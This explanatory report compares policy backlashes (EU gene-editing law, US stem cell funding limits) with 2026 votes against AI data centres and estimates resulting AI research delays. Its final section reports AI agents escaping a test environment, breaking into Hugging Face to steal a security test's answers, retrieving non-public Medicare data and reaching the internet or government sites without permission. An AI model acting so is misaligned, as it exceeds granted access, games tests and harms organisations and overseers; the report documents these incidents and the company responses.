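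By 2021 the Commission had concluded, in a study held by the Council of the EU, that most development of the new techniques was taking place outside the EU. It proposed looser rules in 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026, and they entered into force on 16 July, according to the European Commission. They apply only from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then.

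The law covers plants made by targeted changes to their own DNA or by adding genes from species they could breed with. A plant counts as conventional if officials verify that its changes are of a kind that conventional breeding could also produce. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GM label. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades. The law does not ease the rules for crops with genes from unrelated species, the kind that started the dispute.

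Public opinion had probably softened, though less than one widely cited statistic suggests. Ichim reports that the share of Europeans worried about GM ingredients fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019. But GM ingredients ranked seventh of 14 food worries in the first survey and eighth of 15 in the second, so people may have named fewer worries of every kind. Better evidence of softening is that in 2010, 55% supported apples with added genes from related species, while 33% supported ordinary GM apples, a distinction the new law also makes.

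Opposition continues. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reported that Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a campaign group, objected that the law creates "invisible and undetectable" plants. Campaigners also fear that patents will strengthen the largest seed companies.

Europe loosened its rules about 30 years after the first GM soybean shipments in 1996, and almost 28 years after the last approval before the moratorium. Farmers and breeders will wait another two years for the new rules to apply.

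## US funding limits on embryonic stem cell research

The European moratorium on GM crops applied to sales and reduced research only indirectly. The United States restricted frontier research directly in August 2001, when it limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. The dispute arose from moral objections to how scientists obtained the cells, not from an accident. Because the limit applied to one narrow field from a known date, economists could measure its effect on research more directly than they could for nuclear power or GM crops.

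### A moral objection and a compromise

Embryonic stem cells come from the inner part of an embryo about a week old. They can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, and scientists hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue, such as the brain cells that people with Parkinson's disease lose. A stem cell line is a colony descended from one embryo's cells. It can grow indefinitely, so one laboratory can supply many others. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with money from the biotech company Geron.

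Scientists derived the stem cell lines from embryos left over from fertility treatment, and removing the cells destroyed them. People who believed an embryo was already a human life thought this was wrong, however useful the research might be.

Since 1995 Congress had barred federal money from research that destroys embryos. The Clinton administration decided that the government could pay for research on stem cell lines derived with private money, and in August 2000 it invited grant applications. George W. Bush had opposed federal funding as a candidate, according to PBS (2001). He took office before NIH had awarded any grants, and his administration put the applications on hold.

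On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing stem cell lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made", but not on new ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) said that more than 60 lines existed, but *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, a comparison of American and British policy, puts the eligible number at 21. Most of the older lines were also contaminated by the mouse cells on which scientists grew them, so few were suitable for treating patients. States, companies and charities could still fund research on any line.

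The funding limits became policy because President Bush shared a minority's objection, not because of a mass backlash. The Week's *‘Snowflake’ babies*, a press digest from his second term, reported that a growing majority of the public wanted scientists to be able to use leftover embryos. Congress passed a bill to expand the funding, and Bush vetoed it in 2006.

The 2001 policy also gave the field its first federal grants. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cell research, out of roughly $550 million for stem cell research of all kinds. The policy therefore denied American scientists money they had expected but did not cut their existing funding.

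### Measuring the American shortfall

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect by counting citations to 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells. NIH had identified these papers as important in June 2001, two months before Bush's announcement. Scientists who build on a discovery normally cite the paper that reported it, so citations to a field's founding papers show how much follow-on research each country is doing.

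They compared these with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, and no new policy restricted it. Laboratories rarely worked on both subjects, so scientists who gave up on stem cells were unlikely to distort the comparison by moving into RNA interference.

The calculation compares the United States with other countries, to account for worldwide changes in interest in stem cells, and compares stem cells with RNA interference, to account for any general decline in America's share of science. Suppose that before the policy, American laboratories produced 50 follow-on papers in each field for every 50 from abroad. If the ratio later stayed at 50 to 50 for RNA interference but fell to 30 to 50 for stem cells, American stem cell research would be 40% below its expected level.

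Furman and colleagues estimate an average shortfall of 35–40% after the policy, though the yearly estimates vary widely. The ranges in the table are based on the study's standard errors.

| Year | US follow-on research, as % of expected level | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 64 | 38–106 |
| 2000 | 89 | 58–136 |
| 2001 | 49 | 30–79 |
| 2002 | 43 | 28–65 |
| 2003 | 40 | 30–53 |
| 2004 | 67 | 49–91 |
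| 2005 | 74 | 59–93 |
| 2006 | 66 | 48–90 |
| 2007 | 79 | 52–120 |

The shortfall appeared too early for the August announcement to explain all of it. Projects in this field take about six months to a year to reach publication, so work on most 2001 papers began before the announcement. The economists attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election. If they are right, doubt about future grants slowed research almost as much as the policy itself.

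By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant, but it may not have closed. The best estimate was still about a fifth below the expected level, and the data were also consistent with a shortfall of almost half. The 1999 figure is another reason for caution, because it was as low as those for 2004 and 2006 even though the policy did not yet exist. Few papers had come out by then, so chance could explain it. The deep shortfall of 2001–03 is much harder to attribute to chance.

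Converting the shortfalls roughly into time makes them easier to compare with other cases. If the field's output was doubling every year, American research was about 16 months behind in 2003 and about five months behind in 2005. Paper counts are a crude measure of progress, and the growth rate is an assumption, but the delay shrank so quickly that it looks more like a late start than a permanent loss.

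The richest universities recovered most fully. Output at the 25 leading American research universities fell by about 33% on average but returned almost to its expected level after 2003. Output at other American institutions fell by about 46% and recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell the most.

### How much the estimate can show

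The size of the shortfall depends on the comparison. When the economists replaced RNA interference with papers printed next to the stem cell papers, the shortfall was 46% in 2002–03 and 22% in 2004–07. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells, it was 36% in 2002–03 and then disappeared.

They give less weight to that last comparison because scientists could easily switch between kinds of stem cell. But if Americans had moved to adult and animal cells, American output there would have risen and the gap would have looked larger. The gap looked smaller, so either the policy discouraged all American stem cell research, or the United States was losing ground across the field for other reasons.

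The method also measures a country's position relative to others, so some of the American shortfall may reflect growth in Britain, Israel and several Asian countries, which were increasing their support for the research. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of how much research was lost worldwide. The study found no significant change in stem cell research as a whole compared with RNA interference, but the margin of error ranges from a 40% fall to a doubling. The method also cannot count work that took an entirely new route and had no reason to cite the 16 papers.

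Simple counts of papers have produced conflicting answers. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. American laboratories fell significantly behind those elsewhere after 2002. But American institutions were still entering the field, and made up 11 of the 24 institutions that published their first paper in 2003 and 21 of the 50 that did so in 2004. American papers also appeared in more influential journals on average. Owen-Smith and McCormick thought the gap could be closed, but they had no comparison field and so could not say how much of it the policy had caused.

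In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found that the funding limits had no significant overall effect after a brief lag. Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, the same as their share of RNA interference papers and more than their 29% share of other stem cell research. In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012), Löser, Kobold and colleagues reported that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

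These results conflict less than they seem to. By Vakili and colleagues' count, only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years, so even a severe early shortfall would barely change the total for the decade. The US may also have lost ground despite an equal share, since its researchers were the first to isolate the cells and it might otherwise have done better than average. The evidence fits a sharp slowdown of about three years followed by a substantial recovery, but the size of any remaining gap is uncertain.

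Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that American performance in deriving new lines declined relative to other work on the cells, but only by about 6%. Derivation was the part of the field that the policy targeted most directly, and it accounted for less than a tenth of all papers.

### Private, state and foreign money

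Private funding was available from the start, and Furman and colleagues judge that it roughly matched public funding in the years after the announcement. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Few universities could raise that much. Scientists with federal grants had to keep their work on unapproved lines physically and organisationally separate from the work those grants funded, which could mean a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, said the restrictions took up time and resources. "I'm limiting my effort in this field," he told The Scientist for its article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

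In November 2004 Californians voted for Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research, including work that the federal government would not fund. By 2007 the states together were providing $250 million a year for research on human embryonic stem cells, about ten times what the federal government had spent in 2005.

State money came too late to start the recovery, however. New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects in December 2005, after American output had begun to rebound, and by 2007 only a small part of the promised money had reached laboratories. The effect of state funding appeared after about 2007. Until then, publications had followed similar paths in states with and without funding programmes. Output then rose quickly in the states that had started early and fell in those that offered nothing. California came to produce 30%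 of the American papers and Massachusetts 12%, so much of the relocation took place inside the United States.

American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules. Nearly 30% of their papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. They collaborated with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. In other stem cell research and RNA interference, the ratio was 1.5. In interviews for a doctoral thesis that Vakili and colleagues cite, scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference.

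### Reprogrammed cells from Japan

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University found a way to avoid using embryos. They added four genes to mouse skin cells, turning them into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones. A year later Yamanaka's team and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells.

The American restriction does not easily explain this discovery, because Yamanaka worked in Japan and his first success used mouse cells, which the restriction did not cover. The US government was also funding alternatives. Bush (2001) said in a radio address that it would spend $250 million that year on stem cells from animals, adults, placentas and umbilical cords. If money for alternatives had been the deciding factor, the breakthrough would more likely have come from an American laboratory.

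Moral concern probably played a part. Yamanaka has described looking at an embryo under a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic and wanting to find another way. Japan's own restrictions also gave its scientists practical reasons to look for a substitute. Vakili and colleagues class Japan among the constrained countries, and it produced only 4% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 9% of those on other stem cells.

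Reprogramming also depended on embryonic stem cell research, which it promised to replace. Yamanaka and Takahashi chose their candidate genes largely for their importance in mouse embryonic stem cells, and scientists needed human embryonic stem cells to check how closely reprogrammed human cells matched them. A ban on all embryonic stem cell research, including work on mice, might well have delayed reprogramming. The American policy more plausibly helped the method spread after 2006, because scientists could use federal grants for reprogrammed cells without building a second laboratory.

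### The 2009 reversal and its relevance to AI

Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13505*, lifted the limit on 9 March 2009, which had lasted seven years and seven months. Scientists could use federal money to study newer lines, but still not to derive them, because Congress had kept a ban on destroying embryos. NIH issued detailed rules in July and approved the first new lines in December. American research output did not surge immediately. *The race is on*, an analysis of papers from 2008 to 2010, found that it was growing more slowly than foreign output and fell in 2010, though many of the new grants had probably not yet led to publications.

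The moral dispute continued in January 2026, when NIH stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines while it reviewed whether reprogrammed and adult cells could replace them (NIH, 2026). Reprogrammed cells had once helped scientists avoid a restriction, but were now used to argue for a new one. Scientists may still use the 503 embryonic lines already approved. In its *Public Comment* (2026), the Charlotte Lozier Institute urged NIH to end funding for the research entirely, while ISSCR, an international society of stem cell researchers, said that continued investment was essential.

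Stem cell researchers needed several years to replace the federal money they had expected. Leading AI developers would have much less to replace, because private companies already pay for most frontier AI research. A president who withdrew federal grants for this research would mainly affect universities, probably the poorer ones most. The companies would keep training new models and might find it easier to recruit academics who had lost their funding.

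Laws that also apply to private work can have larger effects. Ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, restricted research on human embryonic stem cells, typically by making it illegal. Between 1999 and 2010, they produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers. Countries with permissive policies produced 54% and 43% respectively, so much of the research that the restrictive countries gave up may have been done elsewhere.

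## Votes and moratoriums against AI data centres in 2026

The largest backlash against AI in 2026 targeted data centres, whereas the limits on stem cell research withheld money from laboratories. A data centre is a warehouse of computer chips, and AI companies need very large ones to train their models and run them for customers. During the year, local voters and the governors of New York and Texas restricted new data centres. These restrictions concern land, water and electricity. They don't restrict AI research directly, but that research depends on the chips that data centres house.

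### Opposition before the midterms

AI was already unpopular early in the year. In March, an NBC News poll found that 26% of voters viewed it positively and 46% negatively (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). Only Iran and the Democratic Party rated worse. Gallup found that the share of Generation Z who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted AI companies to stop or slow down pending safety checks.

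*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a Gallup report (Jones, 2026), found that seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, and 48% strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed having a nuclear plant nearby, according to *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026).

Opposition seems to have grown quickly. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025). The Pew Research Center found that views became more negative between January and September 2026 (Kennedy, 2026). After the November elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported less opposition than Gallup had. The two pollsters asked different people different questions, so this is weak evidence that opposition had begun to fade.

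Many of these opinions may be loosely held. Pew found that many people were unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that few respondents claimed to know a lot about them. Pollsters also give different accounts of the party split. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern about AI's effect on the environment. But *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that attitudes in a July poll were splitting along party lines, with Democrats driving the opposition.

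Local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed data centres worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who was up for re-election, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre. The surrounding county had voted heavily Republican in 2024, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. The same week, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis council member who supported a data centre. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

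In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stopped construction of new data centres above 50 megawatts for a year, the first statewide moratorium of its kind, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. President Trump called it "a terrible decision". His administration preferred a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data centres would cover their own energy and grid costs. Republican governors joined the pledge that month.

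### The local votes of 3 November

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reported that early returns suggested about two dozen restrictions had passed. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reported that in the final count, voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 contests. The later total is higher mainly because it includes 13 defeated proposals that favoured data centres. Voters approved 27 of the 28 proposed limits, rejecting only an extra review of large developments in Harwood, North Dakota.

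| Outcome against data centres | Contests |
|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, including bans on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Defeats for rezonings, land uses or a developer's terms | 6 |
| Advisory votes | 9 |

The near-unanimous result overstates how hostile the country is, because opponents chose many of the places that voted. By September, citizen petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). People rarely organise a petition against a project their neighbours welcome. Still, *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI* (Minevich, 2026) reports that the margin exceeded 70% in most contests, so the opponents had judged local opinion well.

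The local votes probably did little to reduce the country's total computing power. A developer who loses in one Ohio town can try the next county. A statewide rule would be much harder to avoid, but none was on the ballot. Ohio campaigners proposed a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts but failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They now hope to put it to voters in November 2027.

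### What the new Texas governor can do

The race for governor of Texas could matter more than all 41 local measures. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Texas to provide 41% of new American data centre capacity in 2028, according to Curi. Kanchwala reports in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* that another firm, GLJ Research, puts the state's share of the capacity due by 2030 at about a quarter.

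Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had courted the industry for years, but in August he paused new connections to the electricity grid, pending an audit. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, after winning every previous race for governor by at least ten percentage points. Hinojosa promised to keep a moratorium on construction until the state passed a law on the effects of data centres on water, electricity, air and property rights.

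She cannot pass that law alone, and Democrats won the Texas House but not the Senate. But a governor can veto bills and, with the Senate's approval, appoint the commissioners who regulate the state's electricity. Abbott's pause suggests that a governor can also delay grid connections without a new law. A ban on construction itself would be easier to challenge in court.

If the legislative session ends in mid-2027 without a law, Hinojosa can try to keep the pause in place, which gives Republicans who want building to resume a reason to negotiate. SemiAnalysis expects extended delays in Texas if a pause lasts more than six months. But a pause on grid connections may not stop a developer who generates power on site. In Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 59 gas turbines without permits at one data centre, according to a Reuters analysis that Transformer cites.

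### Electricity bills, land and Donald Trump

Electricity bills were probably the most widespread complaint. Wholesale electricity prices near some data centres had risen by as much as 267% in five years, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Gioino cites. Researchers at Cornell University found that data centre operators were paying about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. If other customers pay the rest, they have a reason to object to a data centre even if they have no opinion about AI.

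Betz (2026) writes in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters also wanted more control over what companies build near their homes. Pollution mattered too. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the results to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. Water was another common worry, although Nolan notes that most AI data centres may use less of it than some early estimates claimed.

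Critics said that data centres employed too few people to justify their state incentives, while building unions expected years of construction work. The companies were also less welcome because people feared what AI might do to other jobs, and because the companies' own leaders had warned about AI's dangers. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said the "titans of Silicon Valley" were digging bunkers for themselves while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

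The results could also be read as a vote against Trump. Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained at least 262 state legislative seats, so many candidates who criticised data centres might have won anyway. The governors' races are therefore poor evidence about AI. The local measures are better evidence because voters were deciding on data centres rather than a party or candidate, and because several of the year's defeats for data centres came in Republican areas. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

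In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This probably overstates how highly voters prioritised the issue, because the question named AI and respondents could call several issues major. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. As late as September, it also ranked very low in responses to Gallup's open question about the country's top problem.

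These motives affect how long the restrictions are likely to last. A voter angry about bills might accept a data centre if its owner paid for its power lines, but a voter who fears AI itself would not. The exit poll cannot distinguish between these two groups.

### From lost sites to slower research

AI companies use computing power to train new models, test ideas for improving them and serve customers. A shortage of data centres could make training runs smaller or later, reduce the number of experiments and limit how many customers the companies can serve. Serving fewer customers would also leave them less money for the next round of chips.

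The votes came too late to change much before 2028. SemiAnalysis found that most American data centres due in 2027 were already under construction. Minevich cites analysts who think 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity may not come online by 2027, but much of that shortfall could have causes other than the election.

Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of new American capacity in 2028 could face delays. Texas would account for 41 percentage points. The other 25 or so presumably come from Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, which rank next for new capacity and where Democrats also won. The figure therefore seems to include every planned site in the four states. This is close to a worst case, because the winner in Arizona had not clearly promised restrictions and most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

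Even so, the two-thirds figure can show roughly how much research the votes might delay. Suppose that the stock of computing power would normally triple in a year, from 1 unit to 3, and that algorithms become six times as efficient. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about that size in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Effective compute would then grow 18-fold. If two-thirds of the 2 new units slip past the end of the year, the stock reaches only 1.67. By the delay formula used for other cases:

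delay = ln(3 ÷ 1.67) ÷ ln(18) ≈ 0.20 years, or 2.4 months

The shortfall is about a quarter of an order of magnitude. If algorithms did not improve and all progress came from hardware, the same shortfall would delay progress by 6.4 months.

The tripling is an assumption. Genewein and colleagues' factors for chip prices and spending multiply to give growth of 3.75 times a year. At that rate, the stock would reach 1.92 units instead of 3.75, and the delay would be 2.6 months. The delay barely changes because faster growth increases both the shortfall and the progress made each month. The table starts from this version and changes one assumption at a time.

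| Assumption | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| Computing power grows 3.75-fold, algorithms improve sixfold, two-thirds of new capacity is late | 2.6 |
| Only the Texas capacity is late | 1.4 |
| A quarter of new capacity is abroad and on time | 1.8 |
| Companies use every chip for research | 0.9 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold | 2.2 |
| Algorithms improve more slowly because researchers run fewer experiments | 3.5 |
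| Algorithms do not improve at all | 6.1 |

All of these delays would shrink once the late sites opened. If the sites opened six months into the next year, the stock of chips could return to its old path, and the only lasting loss would be the research not done in the meantime.

### Moving the work and protecting research

Capacity abroad reduces the delay because the votes restrict only American sites. The table's one-quarter share is illustrative, and the real share could be higher by 2028. In July, the United States gave the United Arab Emirates wider access to Nvidia's chips. But other countries have their own rules. Australia announced energy and water requirements for AI data centres the same month and plans to legislate in early 2027.

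Projects can also move within the United States. Several analysts expected this, according to Kanchwala. A developer might prefer a site in Louisiana to a long wait in Texas. Moving takes time, because a new site needs land, permits and a power supply. A company that has already ordered its chips might install them in an older data centre in the meantime.

Companies can also give research priority over customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its computing power for research on more capable models and 19% for customers. Dean and Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, invented these figures to show what a public disclosure might look like. If the company had expected 3.75 units of computing power, research would have used 2.4 of them. With only 1.92 units in total, research would fall a fifth short even if the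 company served no customers. The delay would be slightly under a month.

No company would go that far, because customers pay for the chips. But a data centre shortage would let a company charge its remaining customers more, so it could perhaps protect most of its research without losing much revenue. In that case, the public would first notice the shortage as higher prices and slower service.

Dean and Larsen want to use the same choice to slow AI deliberately. In another of their examples, a company cuts the share of computing power it spends on research from 66% to 20% and gives most of the rest to customers. Research would then have 3.3 times less computing power, which would cause a delay of about four and a half months at the growth rates above. That is longer than the delay in the example of late data centres, and it would not require cancelling any data centres.

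### Do algorithms matter more than data centres?

The example treats algorithms as though they improve at the same speed whatever happens to the supply of chips. In practice, researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

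With half as much computing power and the same researchers, software would improve at about 73% of its normal speed. If the shortage in the example built up gradually over the year, algorithms would improve roughly 4.7-fold instead of sixfold, and the total delay would rise from 2.6 to 3.5 months. The added delay is harder to recover than the rest, because chips that arrive late cannot undo the delay to the previous year's experiments.

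The exponents are uncertain, and they matter more as AI takes over research, because AI workers also run on chips and a chip shortage would reduce labour as well as experiments. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half once growth in research computing power is included, and argues that this strengthens the case for rules restricting that computing power.

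Some algorithms work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run 4 times as efficient. Companies short of chips would see only part of the benefit of such a technique. Davidson thinks the effect on yearly measurements is small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

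The strongest reason to expect a short delay comes from Anthropic's internal measurements of progress, which its chief science officer published on 4 December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that number in any single run.

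A run of that size does not need an enormous data centre. Suppose one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. About 29,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days using 40 megawatts, which is below New York's 50-megawatt limit. Under the 25-megawatt limit in many of the local measures, the same run would take about 160 days.

The statement covers most but not all of the year's models. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The research behind a modest training run may use many times as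 many chips as the run itself.

Kaplan's two claims are compatible, and together they suggest that data centre restrictions would make each improvement in algorithms take longer to find but would not prevent any particular model. Davidson mentions rumours that algorithms are improving tenfold a year. At that rate, the delay in the example would be 2.2 months if improving algorithms did not require chips, and somewhat longer if it did.

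### The fall in AI shares

The votes could also slow AI by making investors less willing to fund it. On 5 November, two days after the election, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), named three worries: how companies would finance AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

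Only the last of these worries came from the vote. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). They had already fallen by more than 10% in October, before anyone knew the results. Investors may have expected a Democratic win, but doubts about returns on AI spending were unrelated to zoning in Ohio.

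Share prices affect research only if they change what companies spend. A company with large profits can keep building when its shares fall, while one that depends on borrowing or selling new shares may have to cut back. If nervous investors reduced the yearly growth in hardware spending from 2.5-fold to 2-fold while algorithms improved sixfold a year, the field would lose a little under a month of progress for every year this lasted. Reduced spending, unlike a construction delay, would leave no half-finished sites that could later help make up the loss.

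A shortage of data centres might help some investors. Kanchwala reports that many analysts did not expect slower construction to reduce demand for AI computing. If demand holds up, owners of existing data centres could charge more, while companies that sell chips and equipment for new ones would lose sales.

### After the election

Most of the winners were not due to take office until January 2027, so the first weeks after the vote brought many proposals. The boldest would apply to AI development as well as data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress from Arizona, called on her party to make a pause on advanced AI development its first priority. Senator Bernie Sanders and others preferred "democratic oversight" to an outright ban.

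Trump can veto anything Congress passes, so Democrats' main powers are hearings, subpoenas and control of the budget. Greg Casar, who leads the party's progressives in the House, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Some AI bills have support from both parties, but one of them, the Create AI Act, would help research by making permanent a programme that lends computing power and data to scientists who cannot afford their own.

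State governments can do more about data centres, and many may impose conditions instead of bans. Minevich suggests developers pay for their own grid upgrades, sign longer contracts, publish their water and energy use, and use less power when demand peaks. Researchers at Duke University estimate that the existing American grid could supply about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25% over the year. That is at least five times the 10 to 15 gigawatts that analysts fear will be late. Such conditions would make data centres cost more to run, but companies might not have to wait for new power plants.

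Local opposition has continued in the meantime. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote on three more measures in December. Campaigners in Massachusetts have proposed that every new data centre should need approval from two-thirds of local voters, and the proposal could be on the ballot in November 2028.

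## AI incidents, company pauses and new rules in 2026

Votes against data centres restrict the buildings that AI companies need. In 2026 companies and governments also had to respond to the behaviour of AI systems, after AI agents (which carry out tasks on their own) got into computers without permission. OpenAI paused some of its training, and governments mostly restricted releases or demanded more reporting.

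### Incidents that surfaced months later

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models stole the answers to the security test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

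OpenAI then reviewed its records and found more cases. By 16 October it had published 19 incidents of agents misbehaving, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

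The breach with the clearest political effect happened in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs, and staff did not see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

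The warning came 83 days after the breach. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 70% in that time. By the time a government hears about an incident, the models in training may be considerably more capable than the one that caused it.

In *AI 2027*, the public learns about the most dangerous model from a whistleblower. In 2026, much of the news came from OpenAI, so the company strongly influenced when people could react. A company that searched its records less carefully, or published less, might have faced a smaller backlash.

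### OpenAI's pauses

Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and then decided project by project what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a model in development.

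OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training gained limited access to the internet on the 20th. It stopped that run, and then all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

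OpenAI stopped research and kept selling. Most rules that follow a backlash do the opposite. Europe's moratorium on GM crops, for example, stopped new sales but left research legal.

### Public pressure or internal alarm?

OpenAI gave internal reasons for the pause. In its August statement, it cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability defined in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) had noted in July that OpenAI promised in that policy to "halt further development" at that level until safeguards were good enough. In September, OpenAI explained that its safety case for the training run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The incident disproved that assumption, which was reason enough to stop.

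Outside pressure and the prospect of bad publicity may have helped turn OpenAI's cancellation of one training run into a general pause in September. OpenAI seems to have stopped the affected run before the public knew about the incident. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. By then, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

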